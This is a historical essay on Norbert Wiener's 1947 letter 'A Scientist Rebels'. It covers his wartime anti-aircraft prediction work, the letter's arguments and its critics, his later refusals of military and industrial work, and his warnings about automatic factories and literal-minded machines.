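# Norbert Wiener's 1947 letter "A Scientist Rebels" and his refusal of military research

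## Wiener's war research and the postwar demand for it

*A Scientist Rebels* is an open letter by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener, published in *The Atlantic Monthly* in January 1947. A researcher working on guided missiles (missiles that can change course after launch) at a large aircraft company had asked Wiener for a copy of a paper from the Second World War. Wiener refused and publicly explained why. People still cite the letter in debates about the responsibility of scientists, including AI researchers. The wartime paper grew out of work on aiming anti-aircraft guns, so a missile engineer's interest in it needs some explanation.

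Wiener (1894–1964) took his doctorate at Harvard at eighteen and taught mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from 1919 until his death. The mathematician Irving Segal wrote in *Norbert Wiener* (1992) that by the late 1930s Wiener had few if any equals in a major part of mathematical analysis. Some of his most original work dealt with irregular motion, such as the jittering of a particle in a liquid, and this work prepared him well for his war research.

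### The anti-aircraft predictor

In September 1940, while German aircraft were bombing Britain, Wiener wrote to Vannevar Bush to offer his services (Najafi and Galison, *The Ontology of the Enemy*, 2003). Bush headed the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), which paid for much of American wartime research and owned the results. Wiener settled on fire control, the aiming of guns at moving targets. In his memoir, *I Am a Mathematician* (1956), he compares it to shooting flying ducks, where the hunter has to aim ahead of the bird. Gunners had to aim far ahead of an aircraft because a shell could take 20 seconds to reach it, and a pilot who weaved in that time would not be where a straight-line prediction placed him.

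The NDRC awarded a contract for the work on 1 December 1940, and Wiener hired Julian Bigelow, a young electrical engineer who had worked for Sperry Gyroscope and IBM. Mindell (1996) follows the project through the NDRC's files in *Datum for its Own Annihilation*. The first design was an electrical network that tracked a curve and extended it. It did well on smooth curves, but when Wiener and Bigelow fed it two straight lines that met at an angle, it oscillated violently at the corner every time they repeated the test.

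Wiener came to think that no adjustment would fix this. A predictor sensitive enough to follow a smooth curve closely will overreact to a rough one, and reducing its sensitivity will make it lag on smooth curves. The best anyone could do was compromise between the two kinds of error. The right compromise depended on how aircraft actually fly, so finding it was a statistical problem.

### How the forecast works

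In 1941, Wiener worked out prediction theory, the mathematics of estimating a fluctuating quantity's future value from its past. One such quantity is an aircraft's sideways distance from its average course. The theory assumes that the fluctuation's statistical properties stay the same over time, which is what "stationary" means in the title of Wiener's report.

The first step is to measure how the quantity correlates with its own past. Multiplying each value by the value k seconds earlier and averaging the products over a long record gives the autocorrelation, R(k). R(0) is the variance, the average squared deviation. Old values help predict new ones if R(k) stays close to R(0) as k grows, but are nearly useless for prediction if it drops quickly to zero.

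The forecast for h seconds ahead is then a weighted sum of the present value and the past ones:

x̂(t + h) = w₀·x(t) + w₁·x(t − 1) + w₂·x(t − 2) + …

Every choice of weights leaves some error, and Wiener looked for the weights that minimize the average squared error. He admitted in the memoir that he chose this criterion because it made computation easy, not because of its military significance. In the 1961 preface to *Cybernetics* (1948), his book on control and communication in animals and machines, he called it the simplest criterion but by no means the only usable one.

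The weights are right when the remaining error has no correlation with anything already observed. If some correlation were left, a change in one of the weights could exploit it and shrink the error further. Written out, that condition is

R(h + k) = w₀·R(k) + w₁·R(k − 1) + w₂·R(k − 2) + …  for every k = 0, 1, 2, …

with R(−k) equal to R(k). Nothing appears in it except the autocorrelation and the weights, so whoever has the statistics can solve for the weights. Wiener worked in continuous time, where the sum turns into an integral:

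R(h + τ) = ∫₀^∞ w(s)·R(τ − s) ds  for every τ ≥ 0.

By luck, this was a slight extension of an equation that he and the mathematician Eberhard Hopf had studied in the early 1930s, and he knew how to solve it. A second version of the problem allowed for errors in the observations. Solving it required the statistics of those errors as well, and the solution could also be used to separate a signal from noise.

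As an example with invented numbers, suppose the correlation of an aircraft's deviation decays by a factor of 0.9 each second, so that R(k) = 0.9ᵏ·R(0), and the gunner wants a forecast two seconds ahead. If w₀ = 0.9² = 0.81 and all the other weights are zero, the left side of the condition is 0.9ᵏ⁺²·R(0) and the right side is 0.81 × 0.9ᵏ·R(0), which are equal for every k. The best forecast is therefore 0.81 of the present deviation. An aircraft now 100 metres to the right of its average course should be about 81 metres to the right in two seconds. For this particular process, its earlier positions do not improve the forecast.

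The expected squared error is (1 − 0.81²)·R(0), or about 34% of the variance. If the typical deviation is 100 metres, the typical miss is about 59 metres. At 20 seconds ahead, the weight on the present deviation falls to about 0.12 and the expected squared error rises to over 98% of the variance, so the prediction is hardly better than aiming at the average course.

### Why the predictor never saw combat

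Wiener and Bigelow built a predictor that worked in the laboratory. To imitate an evading pilot, they had a person chase a moving spot of light with a second spot, using a crank that responded in a complicated way and felt wrong. The machine used the statistics of that person's movements to predict the shape of the motion about half a second ahead. George Stibitz of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who supervised the project for the NDRC, tried it in July 1942 and said it felt like having his mind read. Warren Weaver, who ran the NDRC's fire-control section, wondered whether it was "a useful miracle or a useless miracle."

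The problems with Wiener's anti-aircraft predictor were mostly practical, according to Mindell. The theory assumed a very long record of the target's past movement, but a gun crew could track a target for only a few seconds before it had to fire. Squared error was also a poor measure for gunnery, because a shell that bursts more than about ten metres from the aircraft is wasted, no matter how much farther away it is. The circuits were elaborate too. Najafi and Galison add that the predictor never worked more than a couple of seconds ahead, and that data from one pilot did not carry over well to another.

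Hendrik Bode at Bell Labs had a far simpler design, and Wiener's optimal method performed only marginally better on recorded flight paths. By November 1942 Bigelow himself had concluded that the statistical method had no practical application to fire control at that time. The NDRC ended the project in January 1943. Wiener objected that the comparison used only two recorded courses and should have used ten or a hundred. This was a fair complaint about the evidence, but it did not address the problem of having only a few seconds of tracking time.

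The physicist Freeman Dyson, writing in The New York Review of Books, attributes the decision to urgency, because the Army needed something it could mass-produce soon and Bell Labs had it. Mindell is less sure that practicality fully explains the decision. Wiener's two contracts had cost a total of just over $30,000, less than a third of one percent of what the fire-control section and its successor spent, and Weaver thought highly of Wiener's ideas. Mindell suspects that Wiener's awkward fit with the committee's clubby culture, or distrust of his politics, may also have contributed, but he found no document that confirms this, and the test results alone seem enough to explain the decision.

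The system that did see combat combined Bell's M-9 gun director with a new radar and, from 1944, the proximity fuse, a miniature radar in the shell that set off the charge near the target. Its great success was against the V-1, the German flying bomb. Between 17 July and 31 August 1944, the automated guns on the English coast shot down 1,286 of them. The M-9 worked best against targets that flew straight and level, as the V-1 did, with no pilot to take evasive action.

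Wiener and Bigelow had treated both the enemy pilot and their own gunner as feedback devices, which measure the result of an action and use it to correct the next one. This idea outlasted the hardware and led Wiener to cybernetics after the war.

### The "yellow peril"

The NDRC paid Wiener $2,000, its smallest fire-control contract, to write up the theory. On 1 February 1942 it issued the result to a restricted readership as Report 370, *Extrapolation, Interpolation, and Smoothing of Stationary Time Series*. Engineers nicknamed it the "yellow peril", for its yellow cover and its difficult mathematics. A public edition followed in 1949.

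Mindell states that the paper the missile researcher wanted was Report 370. Wiener does not give the title in his letter, and mentions only a paper written for the NDRC, government property and apparently out of print. That description could also fit his final report on the predictor, from December 1942. But Report 370 was the one that other engineers used and extended during the war, and there is no good reason to doubt the identification. Mindell dates the request to 1947, which must be slightly late, since the magazine printed the reply in its January issue that year.

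The report would appeal to a missile builder because it addressed a central problem of guidance. A gun crew makes one forecast per shot and cannot correct it afterwards, but a guided missile has to keep correcting its course. Equipment on board or on the ground must repeatedly extract a position and a speed from a noisy signal and steer by them. The report's last chapter dealt with deriving rates of change from noisy data, and an earlier one explained how to design the filters. Mindell calls the report the basis of postwar work on optimal estimation and control, much of it closely tied to military uses. Wiener added the engineering, but the core mathematics was not his alone. The Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov had independently begun to publish on prediction, which Wiener learned only when Segal happened to mention it.

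### Missiles, secrecy and computers, 1945–1947

Wiener was not a pacifist during the war. He suggested anti-aircraft shells filled with flammable gas, and ways to set fire to forests and grain crops. Mindell finds no sign in the wartime papers of the criticism that Wiener voiced after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. His biographer Pesi Masani thought the failed NDRC project had not contributed to this change, because Wiener's final report had recommended more military research on prediction. Mindell thinks the disappointment must have had some influence. Both the project and the bomb may have contributed, but the timing suggests that the bomb was the larger cause.

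Demand for his paper was meanwhile growing among missile designers, even as the military budget shrank. *In War and Peace* (Stever, 2002), the memoir of a physicist who surveyed the country's missile work for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reports that US defence spending fell 84%, from $81.5 billion in 1945 to $13.1 billion in 1947. All the services still favoured missiles. The Army Air Force alone had 28 missile programmes in 1946, though it cancelled half of them the next year. When Stever toured the field in late 1945, eleven of its projects were for surface-to-air missiles, whose designers faced much the same problem as Wiener's gunners. Aircraft companies were also moving quickly into missile work. Designers with uncertain budgets had good reason to look for theory that the government had already paid for.

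According to Stever's account, he and his colleagues also advised that the development of guided missiles and nuclear weapons should be very closely coordinated, so the connection Wiener would draw between the two was already official thinking. In December 1945 Stever became executive officer of one of the new missile programmes, which MIT, Wiener's own university, was setting up with the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance.

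Many NDRC researchers also remained under secrecy restrictions after 1945. Wiener had first faced such restrictions at the start of his project, when he described his initial ideas on prediction to his MIT colleague Samuel Caldwell. Caldwell immediately classified them, and from then on Wiener could not discuss them freely with the people he wanted to talk to.

Military money was just as prominent in the new field of automatic computing. In 1940 Wiener had proposed to Bush an electronic machine that would calculate in binary and store its numbers on magnetic tape, but Bush thought it too far off to help in the war. The services then paid for much of the field's development, at first because gunnery requires enormous tables of trajectories. The Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory had ENIAC, an electronic computer built at the University of Pennsylvania, and MIT's Whirlwind computer grew out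 of a Navy contract for a flight simulator.

Harvard University and the Bureau of Ordnance, which was also sponsoring missile work at MIT, held a symposium on large-scale calculating machines in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 7 to 10 January 1947. The 1947 report *A Symposium of Large Scale Digital Calculating Machinery* gives a total of 336 participants from universities, industry and government. They saw a demonstration of Harvard's Mark I calculator and a preview of the Mark II, which Harvard was assembling for the Bureau's proving ground in Dahlgren, Virginia. According to the *Harvard Crimson* article *Symposium of Calculator Experts Opens New Computator Laboratory*, Rear Admiral C. T. Joy, who commanded the proving ground, promised in his opening address to make naval calculators available to all scientists.

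The meeting served civilian as well as military interests. Insurance companies and the Census Bureau sent people, and the economist Wassily Leontief spoke about the calculations behind his studies of how industries depend on one another. Another talk covered firing tables, and the list of participants includes Northrop, Hughes Aircraft, United Aircraft and a large contingent from the armed services. Several veterans of wartime fire control also attended. Stibitz spoke on how to organise a large machine, and Bigelow came as chief engineer of the computer project at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. On the last afternoon Caldwell spoke on "Publication, classification, and patents". Wiener had withdrawn, and the published programme lists no paper by him.

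## The 1947 letter, the refusals that followed and the replies

Wiener withdrew from the Harvard symposium because of his letter, which had appeared in that month's *Atlantic Monthly*. The magazine left out the name of the man he was answering, and later accounts differ on who that man worked for.

### Who asked, and when

The *Atlantic*'s editor described the enquirer only as a research scientist at a "great aircraft corporation". The historian Mathieu Triclot identifies the company as Boeing in *Norbert Wiener's politics and the history of cybernetics*. *Scientists, Politics, and the Bomb*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, attributes the request to the Air Force and dates it to 1946. The editor's description deserves the most weight because it dates from the time and presumably came from Wiener. Boeing fits that description, but Triclot cites only the published letter, which does not name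 the company. The Air Force version may confuse the enquirer with his company's customer, since aircraft companies were building missiles for the armed services. None of these accounts names the enquirer.

In his memoir, Wiener misdates the request to the autumn of 1944 and tells the whole story before he comes to Hiroshima. The date cannot be right, because the letter cites the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. A date two years later fits his other recollections. He remembers speaking at about the same time at a Princeton meeting marking the university's bicentennial, which was in 1946. He also remembers asking to be excused from the Harvard symposium about two weeks before it opened in January 1947. He therefore probably wrote the letter in the autumn of 1946, and the later refusals came at the end of that year.

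The mistake affects the question of motive. Wiener recalls in the memoir that a colleague asked about his "newer work" when he was already worrying about the automatic factory, a plant in which computing machines, sensors and motors do people's routine work. The letter doesn't mention factories; in it, Wiener is asked for a wartime paper and refuses mainly because of the atomic bomb. The letter is better evidence of what he was thinking in 1946 than a memoir written about ten years later, in which he may have combined two separate worries.

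### The argument

Wiener begins by saying that the paper belongs to a government organisation, which the enquirer is free to ask for a copy. He spends the rest of the letter explaining why asking him personally is a different matter.

Scholars customarily give scientific information to anyone who seriously asks for it. Wiener thinks they can no longer do this automatically, because Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed that supplying it "is not a necessarily innocent act". He thinks the exchange of ideas needs some limits once the scientist becomes "an arbiter of life and death".

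Wiener also objects that during the war the military kept scientists on related projects, and sometimes on the same project, from talking freely to one another. He predicts that if this continues in peacetime, it will lead to the "total irresponsibility of the scientist" and eventually to the death of science. He does not explain how secrecy makes scientists irresponsible, but presumably he means that people who see only their own piece of a project cannot judge what the whole project is for.

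This is awkward because Wiener is attacking secrecy while keeping something back himself. He admits that acting as the censor of his own ideas may sound arbitrary, but answers, "I will not accept a censorship in which I do not participate." He objects, then, to having no say in the decision.

The memoir is the first place where Wiener addresses why a mathematician should judge better than the officials. He claims only that he had no reason to think their judgment better than his. He writes that some of the high officials of science had less than a tenth of his contact with scientists in other countries, and so were in a worse position to foresee how the world would react to the bomb.

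Wiener supports his claim that scientists lose control of what they hand over by citing the experience of the people who built the bomb. He writes that they ended up giving unlimited powers to the people they were least inclined to trust with them. *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research* (Bridger, 2011) describes the history behind this remark. A small group of prominent scientists had campaigned for a demonstration of the bomb in an uninhabited place, for sharing information about it with the Allies, and for international civilian control of nuclear energy after the war. They had some success only with civilian control, when Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission.

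Wiener then makes a much bolder claim, that spreading information about a weapon makes it "practically certain" that someone will use it. He gives no argument for this in the letter, but he does in the memoir. The people who ran the bomb project had spent billions of dollars, and sooner or later Congress would ask them to justify it. They would be in a much stronger position if the bomb had helped end the war than if the war had ended without it. The people who run an expensive weapons project therefore have careers that benefit from the weapon's use.

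This is a plausible account of the pressures behind one decision, but it falls well short of near certainty. The same chapter of the memoir contains a counterexample. Wiener mentions that international morality and policy had kept the Germans from using poison gas against cities.

His final premise is about the controlled missile, which he calls a "still imperfect supplement" to the atom bomb and to bacterial warfare, apparently because it could deliver them. He says its only practical use is to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately, and that it gives no protection to civilians at home. He compares the effect of such weapons to the kamikaze, the Japanese suicide attacks, extended to whole nations. He seems to mean that a country that used them would bring about its own destruction.

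Wiener also thinks that merely owning guided missiles would endanger the United States by encouraging the military's arrogance. In his memoir, he adds that by using the atomic bomb, the United States had told every other country that its independence depended on getting a similar weapon quickly, and had shown its rivals that the research would succeed.

The claim about civilians is much too sweeping as a description of missile work in 1946. It leaves out the surface-to-air projects in Stever's survey, which had the same defensive purpose as Wiener's own work on guns. He could have replied that the atomic bomb had made air defence nearly useless. Stopping nine bombers out of ten would have been a triumph in 1940, but if the tenth carries an atomic bomb, it can still destroy a city. But he does not make this argument in the letter, and it would show only that the protection is poor.

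Wiener concludes that since he does not want to take part in bombing or poisoning defenceless peoples, he must take responsibility for whom he tells his ideas. He is treating giving someone information as a way of taking part in what that person does with it. That would be hard to follow as a general rule, since an author rarely knows what readers will do, but it is reasonable here because the enquirer had said what he was working on. The weaknesses in Wiener's claims about missiles therefore don't undermine his refusal. Someone who thinks a particular project is wrong has a reason not to help it, even if other missiles are defensive and some weapons go unused.

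### How little he withheld

Wiener knew his refusal would not keep the paper from the company. He writes that the enquirer can obtain it with enough effort, and that his own protest can only be "pro forma". He is glad the paper is hard to find, but only because this lets him raise the moral issue.

Other engineers already had Wiener's prediction theory, and he was still explaining it in public, as he did in his talk at the Princeton meeting. He admits in the memoir that he knew the material could eventually have military uses. He was counting on his abstract presentation, and on "the natural inertia of many of my colleagues", to prevent anyone from applying it immediately.

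Wiener makes a more demanding commitment about his later work, writing that he does not expect to publish anything in future that "may do damage in the hands of irresponsible militarists". Triclot says that he swears to this, which is too strong for "I do not expect". The commitment is also very vague, because nearly any applied mathematics might do damage in some hands and Wiener does not say in the letter how he would draw the line. A strict reading would have stopped him from publishing much of his work, while a loose one would have ruled out hardly anything.

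### California and Harvard

Wiener had not thought through the consequences of publishing the letter. He had shown it to a colleague with a flair for journalism, who suggested sending it to the *Atlantic* as the basis for a longer article, and Wiener took the advice. In his memoir he remarks, a little sourly, that he was taking on a deep moral commitment while the colleague took on nothing. He says he might have hesitated if he had seen this clearly, although he would probably have dismissed the hesitation as cowardice.

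The first test of Wiener's refusal came when a former MIT colleague, who had returned to the University of California, put his name forward to head or advise a project on mechanical computation. The colleague had done this without asking him, assuming that he would accept. The project was to come under the Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency, but Wiener thought it clear that the military would take up all the capacity of any successful machines for years. The job would also have meant secrecy, a police examination of his opinions and administrative duties. He believed these conditions would have broken him down within a few months.

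When the California invitation arrived, Wiener considered his *Atlantic* letter and felt he had no alternative but to refuse. He adds that he would probably have said no anyway, since he did not see himself as an administrator. His refusal is therefore weak evidence of what he gave up because of the letter.

Wiener had already agreed to speak at the Navy-sponsored symposium at Harvard, organised by Howard Aiken, who ran the university's computing work. He went to see Aiken and explained that the California offer had forced him to take a definite stand. He could not accept one military association and reject another, so he asked Aiken to release him from his promise. He left with the impression that there was time to take his name off the list of speakers.

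When the meeting opened, Wiener found that Aiken had merely drawn a line through his name on the printed programmes, which had gone to the participants and the press. Reporters asked whether this was connected to the *Atlantic* letter. Wiener said it was, took full responsibility, and told them he was acting with Aiken's consent and without personal animosity. The reporters then went to Aiken, who assumed that Wiener had plotted to discredit him and turn the meeting into a public scandal. Wiener thought there would have been no publicity if Aiken had not drawn attention to his absence by the way he crossed out the name.

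This is Wiener's side of the quarrel, from the same chapter in which he misdates the events by two years, and Aiken might have told it differently. But it shows that Wiener's refusal had broadened within a few weeks. In the letter he had declined to supply information for a particular weapon, on the ground that people would use it to kill civilians. Now he was declining to speak at a Harvard meeting about calculating machines because the Navy was helping to pay for it. The letter's argument did not require this, but Wiener thought that, to be consistent, he could not pick and choose among military connections after publicly refusing one.

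He kept to this policy. A contributor to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017) recalls that Wiener refused to work on government-funded projects from then on, at a time when, if the contributor remembers correctly, contracts paid half of MIT's running costs. The mathematician John von Neumann, who was building a computer at Princeton, did accept government money. According to Dyson, the two men saw little of each other afterwards but still respected each other. Wiener had recommended Bigelow, his partner on the anti-aircraft predictor, as the engineer for von Neumann's machine.

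### Objections from the left

Dyson writes that the letter immediately made Wiener, at fifty-two, as famous as he had been as a child prodigy. One of the more searching responses came from the Trotskyist Fenwick (1947) in *Pure Science*, a two-part column for the newspaper *Labor Action*. He called the refusal "an honorable act" and then criticized Wiener's position in detail. He said that people with lower moral standards than Wiener's but more consistent logic had already attacked it successfully.

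Fenwick's first objection was that nobody can tell in advance which results will be militarily useful. He asked whether Wiener, if he was right to suppress some scientific information, should not suppress all new data. The objection applies to Wiener's promise about future publications, but not to the missile request, where the intended use was plain. Wiener had already seen the difficulty. In a passage that Bridger quotes, written after the atomic bombings, he says he does not know how to publish without making his work available to "the strongest hands", and that he does not like the strongest hands of the present time.

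The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who did calculations for the hydrogen bomb, later started from much the same fact and drew the opposite conclusion. He wrote that even the simplest calculation in the purest mathematics can have terrible consequences, and he did not think it immoral to calculate physical phenomena. This argument fits his own case badly. As Bridger points out, his task was to determine whether a hydrogen bomb was possible, so the application was clear. Military usefulness comes in degrees, and an author can often distinguish a missile designer's request from a general interest in statistics. Wiener's conduct at Princeton suggests that he relied on a rough judgment of this kind, although he never made it a rule.

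Fenwick also asked how anyone could oppose killing civilians with missiles but condone the same carnage through area bombing, in which aircraft attack whole districts of a city. Wiener does not condone area bombing in the letter, and his phrase about defenceless peoples includes victims of such bombing. His wartime proposals to burn forests and crops are harder to reconcile with the letter.

Wiener gives a fuller answer in the memoir, nine years after Fenwick's column. He grants that it makes very little difference to the people killed whether the bomb is atomic or conventional, but argues that atomic weapons had changed the number of people needed to do the killing. Earlier great wars had required the sustained will of millions, whereas atomic weapons were so cheap per person killed that a few thousand people could threaten to destroy millions, with little immediate risk to themselves.

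This does distinguish an atomic missile from a fleet of ordinary bombers, which depends on thousands of crew and the factories that supply them. It does not explain what is especially bad about a missile with a conventional warhead, such as the V-1. Nor does it answer Fenwick's further question of why it should be moral to kill a civilian whom the state has put into uniform but immoral to kill one who stayed at home.

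Fenwick also thought Wiener was wrong to blame the military. He argued that scientists, including Einstein, had drawn the Army and Navy's attention to nuclear fission and had pushed the research programme through despite the short-sightedness of senior officers. That history is fair, and Wiener does save his harshest words for "irresponsible militarists". But his refusal would make no sense unless he thought scientists shared the responsibility. He is blunter about his own profession in his memoir, where he says he sensed "the desires of the gadgeteer to see the wheels go round" behind the decision to use the bomb.

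The last objection was that one man's refusal would change nothing. Fenwick argued in the first part of his column that the military now controlled the money, the brains and the fields of research. He added in the second that Harvard, MIT and Columbia had received more than $200 million in research contracts during the war, and that only the government and big business could pay for science on that scale. He called protests like Wiener's "a brave but utopian gesture" and thought only socialism could remove the causes of modern war.

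His account of the money is persuasive even if one rejects the remedy. By calling his protest "pro forma", Wiener had conceded that his refusal would not prevent access to the missile paper. He could hope to have an effect only if others also refused, and he ended the letter by saying that he was bringing it to the attention of other scientists so that they could make "their own independent decisions".

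### What other scientists did

Few American scientists followed Wiener in refusing military research, though the *Atlantic*'s editor had presented his indignation as typical of many of them, and it may have been. Bridger writes that Wiener, the physicist Leo Szilard and a handful of others responded to the bomb by moving into biology, medicine and other fields with less obvious military uses, but most physicists and chemists rejected this course. The scientists who felt responsible for the bomb tended to lobby for arms control instead, and many later became government advisers. Triclot finds that Wiener shared the core position of the Federation of American Scientists, the main organisation of this movement, but played no special part in it.

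Scientists were also arguing about who should pay for research. In August 1947 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the movement's journal, published *Military support of American science, a danger?* by Ridenour and Einstein (1947). According to Triclot, the same issue included an article by Wiener whose title called the armed services unfit "almoners", or givers of charity, for education and science. The article addressed the question of money, which Fenwick had accused scientists like Wiener of missing. Wiener followed it in 1948 with *A Rebellious Scientist after Two Years*, also in the *Bulletin*. Triclot counts both among the many articles Wiener wrote, up to the Korean War, against the arms race and the hydrogen bomb and for an international agreement on atomic energy.

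Colleagues seem to have easily separated Wiener's social concerns from his mathematics. The physicist and historian Steve Heims spent several years asking mathematicians and scientists what they thought of those concerns. According to Technology and Society, they typically began by calling Wiener a great mathematician, then added that he was also an eccentric.

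## From withholding ideas to public warnings about machines

Before he wrote the *Atlantic* letter, Wiener had considered giving up research. In October 1945 he told his friend Giorgio de Santillana that he knew no way to publish without letting his inventions go to the wrong hands. That month he also wrote a letter to MIT's president saying that he intended to resign and leave science for good, but according to Noble's *Forces of Production*, a history of industrial automation, he never sent it. In the *Atlantic* he more or less promised a milder course, which was to keep working and withhold whatever looked dangerous, but he gave up on that within a year.

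### Why he gave up on suppression

In his memoir, Wiener says he wondered whether he should claim a right of personal secrecy to match the government's. He decided that this was impossible because his ideas "belonged to the times rather than to myself". Even if he suppressed every word, other people would arrive at the same results and might say less about the social dangers. He therefore set out to give the new developments as much publicity as he could.

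The memoir is unreliable on dates, but there is earlier evidence. Wiener wrote the introduction to *Cybernetics* in 1947, the year the letter appeared. In a passage reprinted as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* (Wiener, 1948), he says that he and his colleagues cannot even choose to suppress their work. Trying would only leave the subject to the "most irresponsible and most venal" engineers. He thinks the best they can do is make sure a large public understands where the work is heading, and keep their own research to fields far from war and exploitation, such as physiology and psychology. Some people hoped that cybernetics would improve the understanding of society enough to outweigh its contribution to the concentration of power. Wiener called this "a very slight hope".

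There is good evidence that others would have reached the same ideas. Kolmogorov had independently worked out much of the mathematics of prediction, and Wiener was not the only person writing about factories without workers. Noble describes an article in which two enthusiasts, Brown and Leaver, recommended such factories to managers, arguing that machines never get tired or ask for higher wages. They admitted there might be "waves of temporary unemployment", but expected retraining, higher pay and a two- or three-day week to solve the problem. Wiener had feared something close to this, a version of the idea that played down the dangers.

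His argument is weaker on delay. Even if an idea is bound to come out, a few years can matter to the people who have to prepare for it. The argument is also easy to abuse, since anyone who builds a weapon can say that someone worse would have built it otherwise. Wiener did not use it that way. He stopped believing he could keep ideas secret, but he still declined to work on projects he objected to. These positions are compatible because he could choose his own work without being able to control what other engineers discovered.

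Withholding the paper that the missile researcher had asked for achieved little. If Mindell is right that it was Report 370, anyone, including an aircraft company, could buy it as a book in 1949, less than three years after Wiener said he was glad it was hard to find.

Publishing a general theory useful to all kinds of engineers is different from personally helping a missile project, so this does not undercut the refusal itself. But it is hard to reconcile with his statement that he must take responsibility for whom he tells his ideas, because an author cannot control who buys a book. It also weakens his promise about future publications. He could have replied that the work dated from 1942 and was not "future work", but that would be a rather legalistic defence of a moral commitment.

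### The automatic factory

In the late 1940s, Wiener most wanted to warn the public about unemployment. In the introduction to *Cybernetics*, he explains that a fast computing machine could serve as the central nervous system of a factory. Photoelectric cells and thermometers would be its sense organs, motors would do the work, and gauges on the motors would supply the feedback. He thought building such factories would take only the kind of effort that had gone into radar during the war.

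Wiener argued that machine labour has most of the economic properties of slave labour, and that anyone who competes with slaves has to accept the conditions of slaves. The first industrial revolution had already devalued human muscle, since no wage that an American labourer could live on was low enough to compete with a steam shovel. The second would devalue the brain, at least in its simpler decisions. Skilled scientists and administrators might survive, as skilled carpenters had, but the average person would have nothing to sell that was worth anyone's money. Wiener said he did not know whether it was good or bad for machines to take over disagreeable work, but he objected to judging them only by the money they saved. He thought the answer was a society based on values other than buying and selling.

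He took this to the trade unions. *Cybernetics* mentions one or two people high up in the CIO, a federation of American industrial unions, who listened sympathetically but could not take the matter further. In the memoir he describes an adviser with little authority of his own and a senior official of the typographers' union. Wiener thought union officials came straight from the workbench and were too busy with wages and disputes to consider the future of their trades. These approaches must have begun before 1949, the date Noble gives, because Wiener was already describing failed union contacts in 1947.

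The issue came up again in the spring of 1949, when, according to Noble, Philip Alger of General Electric's industrial controls department visited Wiener. Alger asked for advice on servomechanisms, which are control devices that work by feedback, and invited him to speak at the company's site in Schenectady. Wiener refused. In May another General Electric man asked him to lecture to control engineers in Lynn, Massachusetts, and he refused again.

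On 13 August he wrote to Walter Reuther, the president of the United Automobile Workers. In the letter, available as *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (Wiener, 1949), he said that a leading industrial corporation had recently consulted him about servomechanisms and that he had turned it down unconditionally. He told Reuther that his technical advice would have been to build a small, cheap, fast computer, connect it to instruments and motors, and program it for each job. Such a machine could be mass-produced and would lead to the car assembly line without employees. He guessed that the situation would become critical in ten to twenty years, but that large-scale unemployment could come within two years if a war forced industry to replace the workers it lost to the armed services.

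Wiener offered Reuther two courses. The union could help to produce the machines itself and secure the profits for an organisation that served labour, or it could decide that "complete suppression" was best. He would support either without payment. The second offer is odd, because two years earlier he had written that suppression was impossible. He seems to have recognised the problem, since he immediately warned that his own passivity would not make others passive. If Reuther was not interested, Wiener thought he would have to look for a company with an honest and liberal labour policy, though he knew of none that was both trustworthy and strong enough to keep control of the results.

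Reuther was interested and, according to Wiener's memoir, willing to publicise Wiener's ideas in the union's journals. The Walter P. Reuther Library holds copies of their correspondence on labour and automated manufacturing. Triclot adds that the two men considered setting up a permanent council of scientists and trade unionists on technological change, but nothing came of it. Early in the Korean War, Wiener warned Reuther that some businessmen and military men saw preparation for war as a chance to get rid of the unions for good.

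Managers gave him a better hearing than he had expected. He spoke to the Society for the Advancement of Management in the winter of 1949, and an executive of Remington Rand supported him there. In December 1952 he spoke at a symposium of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, where he found the audience larger and much more concerned about the social effects. Time's *Come the Revolution* describes him as guest of honour at one of the Society's dinners in Manhattan, giving his "standard warning" about automatic factories, and reports that many hardheaded businessmen agreed that the revolution he predicted was already in progress.

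These talks qualify Dyson's claim that after the war Wiener decided to have nothing to do with either government or industry. Wiener did refuse to advise General Electric, and Steve Heims, in his introduction to Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), says that he avoided money from government agencies or corporations that might compromise his independence. But he was happy to talk to managers. The difference seems to be that General Electric wanted help building the machines, while the management societies were willing to hear what the machines might do to people. The distinction was not very clear, since his 1949 talk covered the automatic factory "as a technical possibility" as well as its social problems.

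By the mid-1950s Wiener was more hopeful about jobs. Automatic factories would still need repair crews and programmers, and he thought unskilled workers might move up into these jobs if the change was gradual. Large-scale immigration had ended after the First World War, so fewer people were willing to do dull factory work, and the armed services were training many young men as technicians. He thought the automatic factory might have come at the right time.

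### Machines that do exactly what they are told

Wiener also warned about machines that pursue their given goals too literally. This warning goes back at least to 1949, when he wrote an essay on the machine age for *The New York Times*, which never printed it. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes his prediction that machines would do what people asked, "not what we ought to ask them to do". He developed the idea in a December 1959 lecture in Chicago, which became *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) in *Science*, and then in *God & Golem, Inc.* (Wiener, 1964), a short book on cybernetics and religion.

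Wiener begins the 1960 paper by disputing the common belief that machines can produce only what people have put into them, and that people can therefore always stay in control. His main counterexample was a checkers (draughts) program written by Arthur Samuel of IBM. A simple program of this kind scores each legal move by a weighted sum of features of the resulting position, such as how many pieces it has, how freely they can move and how many squares they command. It then plays the move with the highest score. A learning program also reviews its past games and adjusts the weights so that positions typical of won games score higher.

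In *God & Golem, Inc.* Wiener gives 9:4:4 and 10:3:2 as possible weights for command, mobility and pieces. As an invented example, suppose move A leads to values of 6, 2 and 1 for these features and move B to 5, 3 and 3. With the first weights, A scores 66 and B scores 69, so the program plays B. With the second, A scores 68 and B scores 65, so it plays A. The preference for A comes from applying the programmer's rule for changing the weights to the record of past games, not from a direct instruction.

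After 10 to 20 hours of play, such a program could beat the person who had written it. Wiener admits in the book that Samuel was no expert at checkers and that with some instruction and practice he could win again. Still, for a time Samuel lost fairly consistently to his own program, which would hardly have happened if he had foreseen all its moves.

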